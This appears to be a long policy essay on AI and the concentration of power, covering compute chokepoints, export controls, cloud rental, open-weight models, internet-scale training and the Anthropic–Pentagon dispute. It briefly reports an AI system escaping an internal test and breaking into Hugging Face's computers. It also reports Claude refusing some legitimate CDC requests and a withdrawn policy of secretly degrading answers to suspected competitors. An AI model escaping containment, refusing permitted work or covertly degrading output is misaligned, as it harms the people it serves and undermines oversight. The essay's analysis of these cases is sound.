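First, large amounts of compute are *detectable*, because a data centre with tens of thousands of chips needs a lot of power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite photographs, and checks the results against building permits and company statements. A government could try to hide a data centre underground or inside a factory. Photographs also can't show what the chips are doing, so an inspector needs the owner's help to find out.

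Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. Information is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption.

Compute is *quantifiable* too. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they work. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Sastry and colleagues were writing, can carry out up to 990 trillion operations a second, and they assumed that it would manage about 30 per cent of that in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 94 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 100,000 chips. At their assumed rental price of $5.60 an hour, it would cost about $520 million. (They say that this much compute would cost at least $100 million, but their calculation is for GPT-4, which needed only a fifth as many operations.)

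The last property is the *concentrated supply chain*, which Sastry and colleagues compare with the trade in nuclear equipment. Some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, tries to control.

Sastry and colleagues suggest several ways of using these properties. Governments could keep an international register of AI chips, or require cloud companies to report customers who rent very large amounts of compute. More speculatively, a chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. Chips could also require several parties to approve a large training run before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need codes from more than one person. Sastry and colleagues stress that nobody has shown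 that controls built into chips would be secure or practical.

### What export controls have achieved

The American government had already begun to use the bottleneck. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on computing speed and on the speed of data transfer between chips, as well as the equipment for making such chips. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

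In January 2025 the Commerce Department went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework would have given close allies easy access to chips, set quotas for many other countries, and left rivals with almost no access. The new administration announced within four months that it would withdraw the framework. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

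Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, think the rules changed so easily because the government had never defined the danger they were meant to prevent. Biden's order named some fears, such as AI helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, but the government set its limits by compute and never settled what would count as turning AI into a weapon. When companies complained about lost sales, nobody had a test for whether the proposed exports were dangerous, and the debate turned to industrial competition. Their account explains a good deal, but a precise definition would probably not have protected the rules from a president who wanted the sales.

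Gupta and Reddie's main criticism is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ukrainian forces run small AI models on cheap computers with about one-fourteenth of an H200 chip's computing power. Chinese researchers have assembled images for training a model to find radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers, and that training would not need a giant data centre either. Limits on compute would miss both. Gupta and Reddie propose judging systems by their intended use and tested abilities instead, with regularly updated tests that also account for data and algorithms.

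They also point out that Chinese developers trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia had designed a chip for China, the H800, that was nearly as powerful as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which kept it within the 2022 limits. The United States banned its export to China in 2023. DeepSeek's engineers worked around a badly drawn limit, but they still needed thousands of powerful chips.

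Sastry and colleagues had accepted much of the other criticism in advance. They noted that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Biden's order had allowed for such models by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend controls on compute mainly for risks from very large general-purpose models. Compute remains a useful measure for those risks, but a government that relied on it alone would miss many military uses of AI.

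Smuggling has also weakened the controls. In December 2025, the month the administration approved H200 sales, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Nobody knows how many chips reach China this way. Chips are easier to smuggle than fissile material in one respect, because radiation detectors at ports won't pick them up.

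China has also been making more chips of its own. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent. It also estimates that Chinese data-centre chips are still five to ten years behind those of Nvidia and AMD, so the number delivered is a poor measure of the computing power they supply. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

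China's three largest contract chipmakers had 8.5 per cent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to the Taiwanese news report *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (聯合新聞網). They had built many new production lines for older kinds of chip, while demand grew mostly for advanced ones.

The export controls have probably slowed China's access to the best hardware, though we can't tell how fast it would have advanced without them. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the controls still cause costly delays in chipmaking equipment but can no longer determine who leads in AI. They have given the Chinese government a reason to support local chipmakers. Tom's Hardware expected that government's pressure on data centres to buy Chinese chips would limit Nvidia's sales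 even after Washington allowed them. An importing government can therefore reduce a supplier's power by refusing its goods, if it accepts worse ones in the meantime.

### Chips and fissile material

Orwell's first premise is that few can make a costly weapon. AI chips fit it at least as well as fissile material does. Ten states have made nuclear weapons, but no country can yet make the most advanced AI chips on its own. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands, most of the memory from South Korea, and the finished processors mainly from Taiwan.

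The second premise, that few will then hold the item, is true only of large quantities. States do not sell each other weapons-grade plutonium for civilian use, whereas Nvidia wants as many customers as it can get. By January 2026 the world's AI chips had as much computing power as 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A single H100 has typically sold for about the price of a car, and a small firm or a university can do useful work with a few.

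But a few chips cannot train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, not counting the building or electricity. Compute for frontier AI is therefore closer to Orwell's battleship than to his rifle. Price alone keeps most people from owning enough, just as the price of California's tomato harvester shut out small growers.

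Chips also lose their value much faster than fissile material does. Plutonium made for a bomb in the 1960s could still go into one today. Nvidia's H100 chip went on sale in 2022, and by early 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, because customers had moved on to newer chips. Old chips still work, but their owners fall behind. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site of two years ago would have less than a tenth of the capacity of today's largest.

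A supplier that stops selling chips gains power over its customer gradually, because the customer can keep using the chips it already has. Training a model does not use up chips the way an explosion uses up plutonium. The customer can still do everything it could do when sales stopped, and more with better software, but it loses its place among the leaders. Export controls are therefore better suited to keeping a rival behind than to permanently denying it any particular ability.

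The civilian uses of chips also make them harder to supervise. Reactor fuel has a much lower share of fissile uranium than most bombs need, and an inspector can measure the difference. But the same AI chips can train a customer-service program one week and a program for breaking into computers the next. An observer can hardly tell military use from civilian use, so by Vaynman and Volpe's first measure, chips are about as hard to control as a technology can be.

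### Renting compute

A company can also use AI chips without owning any, by sending its data and instructions over a network to somebody else's data centre and getting the results back. Many of the leading developers work this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used at the end of 2025, measured as the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The estimates are rough. For Google DeepMind, the plausible range is about 1 million to 2.5 million.

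| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mainly SpaceXAI itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most powerful AI developers, own very little of the compute they use. Anthropic even uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its competitor SpaceXAI.

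A company that rents out chips has more power over its customers than an arms supplier usually has. Customers cannot stockpile computing time the way a household can stockpile cartridges. A cloud company can also cut off a customer within minutes, whereas the United States could not switch off the Stinger missiles it had sent to Afghanistan.

Large AI developers that rent their compute have some protection against being cut off. OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and those companies need the income to pay for their data centres. If a developer rented equal amounts from five companies and one cut it off, it would lose a fifth of its compute until it found a replacement, which would do serious harm but probably not put it out of business. A small developer that rents from a single company is in a much weaker position, although it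 can usually move to another cloud company if only its current one objects to it.

Renting compute also bypasses border controls. According to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report from LaC News24, American rules bar companies from shipping the most advanced chips to Chinese firms but do not prevent the firms from using those chips remotely. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a data centre in another country without importing any chips.

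Renting chips abroad gives Chinese developers compute that they could not buy. It is easier than smuggling chips, but it leaves them more exposed to American controls. Once a smuggled H200 is running in China, Washington has no further control over it. If the same firm rents an H200 from an American cloud company abroad, Washington could later order the company to end the service. The main difficulty is enforcing such controls when the cloud company is outside American reach or the customer hides behind shell companies.

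### Who should control the bottleneck

Supporters of compute controls believe that future AI models could help someone design a pathogen or attack vital computer systems, or could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. Governments usually regulate products by punishing people who cause harm with them, but no company could pay for the damage from an engineered pandemic, and a terrorist would not care about a fine. A regulator could not rely on recalling a dangerous model either, because someone may already have copied it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must be able to intervene before or during training, and that chips are the easiest input to withhold from developers.

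Critics reply that whoever could withhold chips from everyone would have dangerous power. AI compute is becoming as important to the economy as electricity, and a government that controls who may use it could favour its friends and ruin its opponents. Controls strict enough to stop every dangerous project could also stop a rival party, a newspaper or another country. Critics fear that an authoritarian government with such a system might never lose power, which some consider as bad as the catastrophe the controls are meant to prevent.

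Critics also reject the comparison with uranium, which supporters use to argue that controls on chips can be compatible with freedom. Inspectors watch enrichment plants and reactors, but they don't need to watch the people who use the electricity. The same chips can be used for harmless and harmful work, so a regulator who wanted to stop only the harmful work would have to know what users were doing. Privacy-preserving technology might one day let regulators check that a chip had been used within the rules without learning anything else, but nobody has yet made this work reliably.

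Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised control could help powerful companies capture their regulators and governments suppress dissent. They propose keeping the controls narrow. In 2022, only about one in 400,000 chips produced was an AI chip for a data centre, and no private person runs a training job that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A law could exempt everyone outside large-scale AI computing, let courts review the regulator's decisions, and require the regulator to publish reports and reconsider its limits every year.

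But a narrow rule may not stay narrow, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a certain dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement halves every year. After ten years it would be about 10²³. At the rental price that Sastry and colleagues assumed, the cost would fall from $520 million to about $500,000, and cheaper chips would reduce it further. A regulator that wanted to prevent anyone from gaining that ability would have to supervise far more people each year, including ordinary companies and university departments.

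Supporters can avoid this by aiming only to delay the spread of an ability, which Sastry and colleagues suggest compute controls may do. A regulator could supervise only the largest training runs of the day and raise the threshold as chips improve. With its estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order in little more than two days. A rising threshold would keep the number of supervised companies small. Society could use the delay to prepare vaccines or repair vulnerable software. Critics have a much weaker case against such a regime than against a permanent one. But it would protect people only if they used the delay well, and it would not stop a danger that arose below the threshold.

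Even without such a regime, power over compute would not be widely shared. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, worry that public arguments about data centres distract people from the political and financial influence of AI companies. Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and their shareholders and managers decide who may rent it. In a democracy, a public regulator would at least answer to courts and voters. But the companies compete, and a customer refused by one can try another. A single licensing authority would remove that option unless the law limited its grounds for refusal.

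The supply chain offers some protection against a single country taking control. A global regime would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, each of which could withhold something the others need. The American government has the most influence because chipmakers in the other countries use American software and equipment, but it still had to negotiate with the Dutch government over ASML's exports to China. If one of these governments became oppressive, the others could refuse to supply it, but this would take years to have its full effect because that government's existing chips would keep working.

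## Open model weights and training over the internet

Very few developers can produce a new state-of-the-art AI model, but anyone who downloads the weights of a finished one can give every neighbour a perfect copy. The buyer of a factory rifle can't do this, so neighbours who want rifles too have to find a seller. The gap between who can make the technology and who can have it is therefore wider for model weights than for any gun.

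### What it costs to train, copy and run a model

Renting the chips to train Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, would cost roughly $30 million at the chip speed and rental price that Sastry and colleagues assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 5.4 million chip-hours at that speed. Rental prices have probably fallen since Sastry and colleagues made their assumption, but the $30 million leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

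The finished model has about a trillion weights. They take up 500 to 600 gigabytes at roughly half a byte each, which fits on an ordinary hard disk and takes about 13 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. Running the model at a useful speed, however, requires chips that can hold the whole file in their own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs eight, which cost $240,000 at $30,000 each.

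Most users would share a machine or pay somebody else to run the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, gives prices for two other Chinese open-weight models. Processing 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a million people each used a million tokens a month, an invented figure, serving them for a year would cost about $5.5 million with GLM-5.2 and $143,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ordinary conversations might cost more, because these prices come from long automated runs that reread much of the same text, which providers often discount.

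| Stage | Approximate cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | $30 million | The developer |
| Copying the file | Almost nothing | Anyone who wants a copy |
| Eight chips to run one copy | $240,000 | Anyone who wants to run it on their own hardware |
| Serving a million users for a year | $143,000 to $5.5 million | Whoever runs the service |

The cost of training a model is fixed, but the cost of running it grows with the number of users. At the higher price, a service with 100 million users would spend $550 million a year, 18 times the cost of training the model. Idah, in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, concludes that free weights shift power as well as spread it. Developers can no longer charge for every use, but each company that runs a published model has to buy or rent chips. Nvidia gains from both open and closed models because it sells chips to the developers of each.

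### How far open-weight models trail, and who makes them

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months and seven points. The change between the two estimates is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind, since the margin of error for a single model is often larger than eight points.

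The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance, and concluded that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured lag of four months could be seven or eight. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

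The AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only skill at hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and several simulated networks to break into. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a network that takes 32 steps to break into, and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

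That comparison may not hold for long. Two closed models made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and the institute does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

Most of the leading open-weight models come from four Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. American companies also publish some, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, but keep their best models closed. The Chinese companies have trained their models with surprisingly little compute. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a closed American model released six months earlier, and its training took about 1/86 as many operations. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, but even if it were ten times too high,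 Kimi K2.5 would have used only about one-ninth as many.

Better training methods explain part of this. Another part may come from *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Idah reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of building its later model Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. If the accusation is true, some open-weight models get part of their ability from the closed models they compete with, and closed developers could slow open models' progress by detecting and blocking distillation.

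### If the publishers stopped

A developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, so the model's users are protected if the developer raises prices, changes its rules or goes bankrupt. A company that pays for access to a closed model doesn't have this protection. However, the developer of an open model can still decide not to release its next model.

Some companies that publish their models have already withheld newer or larger ones. Meta, which had published its Llama models for years, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has withheld some of the largest, such as Qwen3-Max. Publishing is expensive for a company that earns nothing from copies, so it needs another reason to publish, such as selling cloud services or weakening a competitor, and that reason can disappear. For the Chinese companies, the government's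 wishes also matter. According to Idah, President Xi called in July 2026 for the world to share AI openly, but he also wanted it to remain "secure and controllable".

If every important publisher stopped today and nobody replaced them, a lag of four months would grow to sixteen within a year. Users could still improve the old models, since adapting a model to a particular job takes far less compute than training one from scratch. A hospital that uses a model to sort letters might never notice the lag, but a company defending its network against attackers who have newer models would notice it quickly. Anyone who holds published weights therefore has lasting control over that particular model but still depends on a few firms for progress.

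### Training across ordinary internet links

Users would depend less on these firms if many small groups could pool their computers to train a large model. The main obstacle is communication between the computers. In ordinary training, each chip works on a different batch of data, and the chips combine their results into one small change to the weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this may happen several times a second, which is why developers put the chips in one building with very fast cables.

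Home internet connections are far too slow for training large AI models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sharing one update to all the weights would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 updates, so it would take around 5,000 years.

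A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, cuts the traffic by letting the machines work alone most of the time:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains alone for a number of steps, up to 500.
3. It works out how far its weights have moved in total and sends only that.
4. The machines average these movements, update the shared model and begin again.

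One exchange replaces 500, so the 5,000 years in the example shrink to ten. Also rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 cuts the ten years to 15 months. Later methods go further by sending only the largest changes, or by sending one part of the model while the machine trains another. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) claims up to 16 times less traffic than DiLoCo. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the machines keep slightly different versions of the model, so they spend less time waiting for one another and failed connections disrupt training less.

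These savings make training less efficient. Machines that train separately produce different versions of the model, and averaging those versions gives a worse result than training together would. Epoch AI cites a finding that going from one group of machines to eight is as wasteful as cutting the compute by a third. If the losses continued at that rate, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result. DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model, so home computers can't use it to train large models. Other methods split the model between machines, but the machines then have to exchange intermediate results throughout training.

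The largest training runs over the internet so far are small by the standards of the leading companies. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained on computers in several countries, has 10 billion weights. Its machines typically trained separately for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on the capabilities index, whereas GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. At the end of 2025 another network, Templar, was still training a model with 72 billion weights.

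Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models. Internet training was growing about twentyfold a year and frontier training about fivefold, so internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will. It thinks the methods could work at frontier scale, but that volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

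Volunteers might still gather enough computing power to replace a publisher of open-weight models. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, a network could carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, more than three times what Kimi K2.5's training needed. This comparison overstates what internet training could do, because Folding@home's computers could work on separate problems and had no shared model to update. But volunteers would not have to match the most advanced models to maintain a supply of useful open-weight ones.

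BlockTrain, a method from the company Spheroid Labs, is meant to let small machines take part in training. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, divide a model into blocks and give each block its own training task, so that no machine has to hold the whole model. They trained very small models to predict text one character at a time. The best was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 3.9 equally likely characters, compared with 3.7 for a model trained in the ordinary way. They did this on a single chip. In a run on three computers connected over the public internet, the figure fell from about 265, which is no better than guessing, to 6.

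The internet run was shorter, so its worse result does not show that the method fails over long distances. But in simulations, quality dropped sharply when fewer than about 60 per cent of the updates arrived in time. Toth and Oprisa also ran a model of 75.8 billion weights across three computers, but its weights were random, so this tested its speed but not the quality of its answers. Their best trained model had about 40 million weights, about 1/25,000 as many as Kimi K2.5. Nobody yet knows whether the method works at a useful size.

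Large companies are also interested in training across long distances, in their case because a single site might not have enough electricity for a very large run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread such a run over a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on regulation, separates this case from training by a community over the internet. A company that owns all twelve sites has as much control over the model as it would with one. Community training would spread control over how a model is made, and it would also weaken rules that rely on finding large data centres. Kembery (2024) warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small models, open weights and scattered training could together undermine such rules even if each was manageable alone.

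### The dispute over open release

In July 2026, reports that the American government might ban Chinese open-weight models led much of the industry to defend open release. Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta. OpenAI joined a later version, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

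The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on strong models without paying for training, and that a supplier cannot trap customers who run their own models. They also think openness makes AI safer, because outsiders can look for faults in a published model and defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a fault in one could affect the whole economy.

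A break-in that same month helped their case. OpenAI's systems escaped from an internal test and got into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. Idah writes that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the suppliers' safety restrictions got in the way of this defensive work, so the staff used an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines. As Idah says, one incident cannot show that open models are safer in general.

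Many signatories would also profit from open weights. Nvidia would sell more chips, Microsoft and Amazon would rent out more computing time, and investors in start-ups would pay less to the leading developers. This may explain why the signatories ask the government to expand access to compute but say little in the letter about who owns it, though it does not make their arguments wrong.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, is more worried about that concentration. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he objects to letting a handful of companies decide, in the name of safety, who may do frontier research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could have secretly worsened the answers given to users who seemed to be training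 a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed the decision was its to make.

He does not think publishing weights is enough, because the full cost of training a new frontier model runs into billions of dollars. He wants governments, charities and companies to pay for a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share compute and strong models. He admits the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would also need someone to decide which projects get the compute, and its funders could withdraw. But one company would have more trouble influencing several funders with different interests than an owner has influencing its own laboratory.

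The technical trend makes his task harder. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and power, points out that computers became smaller and more widespread from the 1970s, while AI systems have been getting bigger and moving into larger data centres. A commons that is adequate this year may therefore be too small in two years unless its funders keep paying more.

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, shares the hope behind open release but doubts that open release can last. He thinks open weights are the only way an AI can really be its user's property, and he compares people who have them to independent farmers and people without them to serfs. But criminals can also get the weights and retrain a model to ignore its maker's limits. He expects open-weight models to help criminals cause some costly disaster, after which governments will panic and ban the models.

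Even so, Alexander would not ban them now. He argues that people rarely make sacrifices to prevent a disaster but react strongly after the first one, so campaigners would waste their influence by demanding a ban early. He thinks waiting is fairly safe for hacking and probably for biological attacks, because the first ones would be small. But he worries that biological attacks are so rare that AI might advance from slightly helpful to extremely helpful before anyone tried one, in which case the first attack would not be small.

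A harder problem for his plan is that a ban would come too late for models already published. AISI stresses that once developers release weights, they permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Even the industry letter accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that altered versions are difficult to trace. A government that banned open weights after an attack could stop companies from publishing and hosting new ones, but the attackers would keep the model they had used.

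How much this matters depends on how quickly defences improve. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers once defenders have used newer models to fix those flaws. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months before similar abilities become freely available, which gives defenders some time to do this. But nobody can fix the human body in the same way, so a model that could teach someone to make a dangerous virus might stay dangerous for decades. The case for checking models before publication is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking.

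American policy is nearly the reverse of this. The government reviews new frontier models under a voluntary scheme, but *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. A missed fault matters more in an open-weight model because nobody can recall it, whereas a developer can still correct or withdraw a closed model after release. The exemption would be easier to defend if American open-weight models stayed well behind the frontier.

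After a model's weights are published, governments can still restrict the chips needed to run it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help only if officials apply them at the right points. The Commerce Department has issued a temporary rule requiring licences to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese and other foreign firms from avoiding export controls by renting chips in those countries. Such a rule can make it harder to serve a published model to millions of people, but it will hardly affect a criminal group that needs only one machine with eight chips.

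### Chalmers on decentralisation and freedom

Alex Chalmers distinguishes decentralisation from freedom in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, which Belshaw attributes to him in *The concentration of power in AI labs*. Both sides of this dispute tend to treat the two as the same thing, and disagree about whether the freedom is worth the danger. Chalmers draws on the idea of Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, that a small self-governing community can be very unfree if its members force one another to conform. On this view, people are freer when they belong to several institutions, each with limited power, and can appeal from one to another.

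Chalmers wrote mainly against activists who want communities to own and run their own small AI models. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes between communities, and he thinks voluntary agreement could not do all that. He repeats Marx's objection to the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that if a production process has to be centralised, changing who owns it will not decentralise it. Internet training is an attempt to decentralise the production process itself, so it could in principle answer Marx's objection, but the largest runs are still far from doing so.

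His alternative comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. She found that some communities had managed them for centuries without a government or a private owner in charge, while others had failed. In the successful ones, the users made and enforced the rules and lived with the results, and higher bodies settled what the users could not. Farmers around Valencia in Spain, for example, share out the water in each canal themselves, and a court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries decides disputes between canals.

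For AI, this would mean that doctors' associations judge medical systems, insurers charge more for careless use, and public bodies refuse to buy products that fail professional standards. Developers would have to satisfy many institutions instead of winning over one regulator. Chalmers admits that none of this would end the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies. He also leaves some matters to governments, including the security of frontier weights and limits on dangerous abilities.

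His approach suits open weights well where users belong to a profession. A medical board can discipline a doctor who relies on an unsafe model, whether she rents it or downloads it. One reader of the essay objected that professions might call a system unsafe only because it threatens their jobs. That is a real risk, although overlapping institutions can check one another as well as the developers. A more serious gap is that Ostrom's farmers knew their neighbours and needed water again the following year. Someone who downloads a model anonymously to rob strangers belongs to no association that could expel him, and he does not have to live with the people he harms.

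## Who commands AI systems once they are running

A company that makes an AI model and runs it on its own servers can keep authority over its use long after release. It can close the account of someone who uses the model to rob people, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the model. In 2026 the American military and one of its main AI suppliers went to court over how far the maker's authority should extend.

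### What a maker can still control

A developer that hosts its own model can see what customers ask of it and decide who may use it. The developer can forbid certain purposes in its terms of use, train the model to refuse certain requests, and stop serving a customer. A rifle maker has no comparable powers. It might write conditions into a sales contract, but the rifle fires for anyone who pulls the trigger, and the maker never learns how they use it.

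Most of these powers disappear when the model moves to the customer's computers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's model, Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't read the military's requests, or alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems.

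| The maker's means of control | Model on the maker's servers | Claude on Pentagon systems | Published weights | Rifle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Forbidding uses by contract | Yes | Yes, but cannot detect breaches | Sometimes, but cannot detect breaches | Rarely |
| Training it to refuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains it | No |
| Switching it off | Yes | No | No | No |

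The maker of a hosted model can keep command of it while it runs. When a model runs on the customer's own computers, the customer decides when and how to use it, and the maker influences it mainly through training done before delivery. That influence can cause problems nobody intended. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice.

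### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began negotiating over a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

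On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to drop both restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He might also obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he applied the label under two separate laws.

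Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, and he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made the more practical argument that commanders cannot rely on a vital system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses of it.

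Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He thought Claude was too unreliable to run weapons on its own, and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

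The two sides disagree about how closely Anthropic wanted to be involved. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If so, the company would have had a say in urgent military decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage terms. Michael later made a broader complaint, telling CNBC in November 2026 that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account of the interview. According to the undisputed facts in the court's order, however, only the two restrictions still divided the sides when talks failed.

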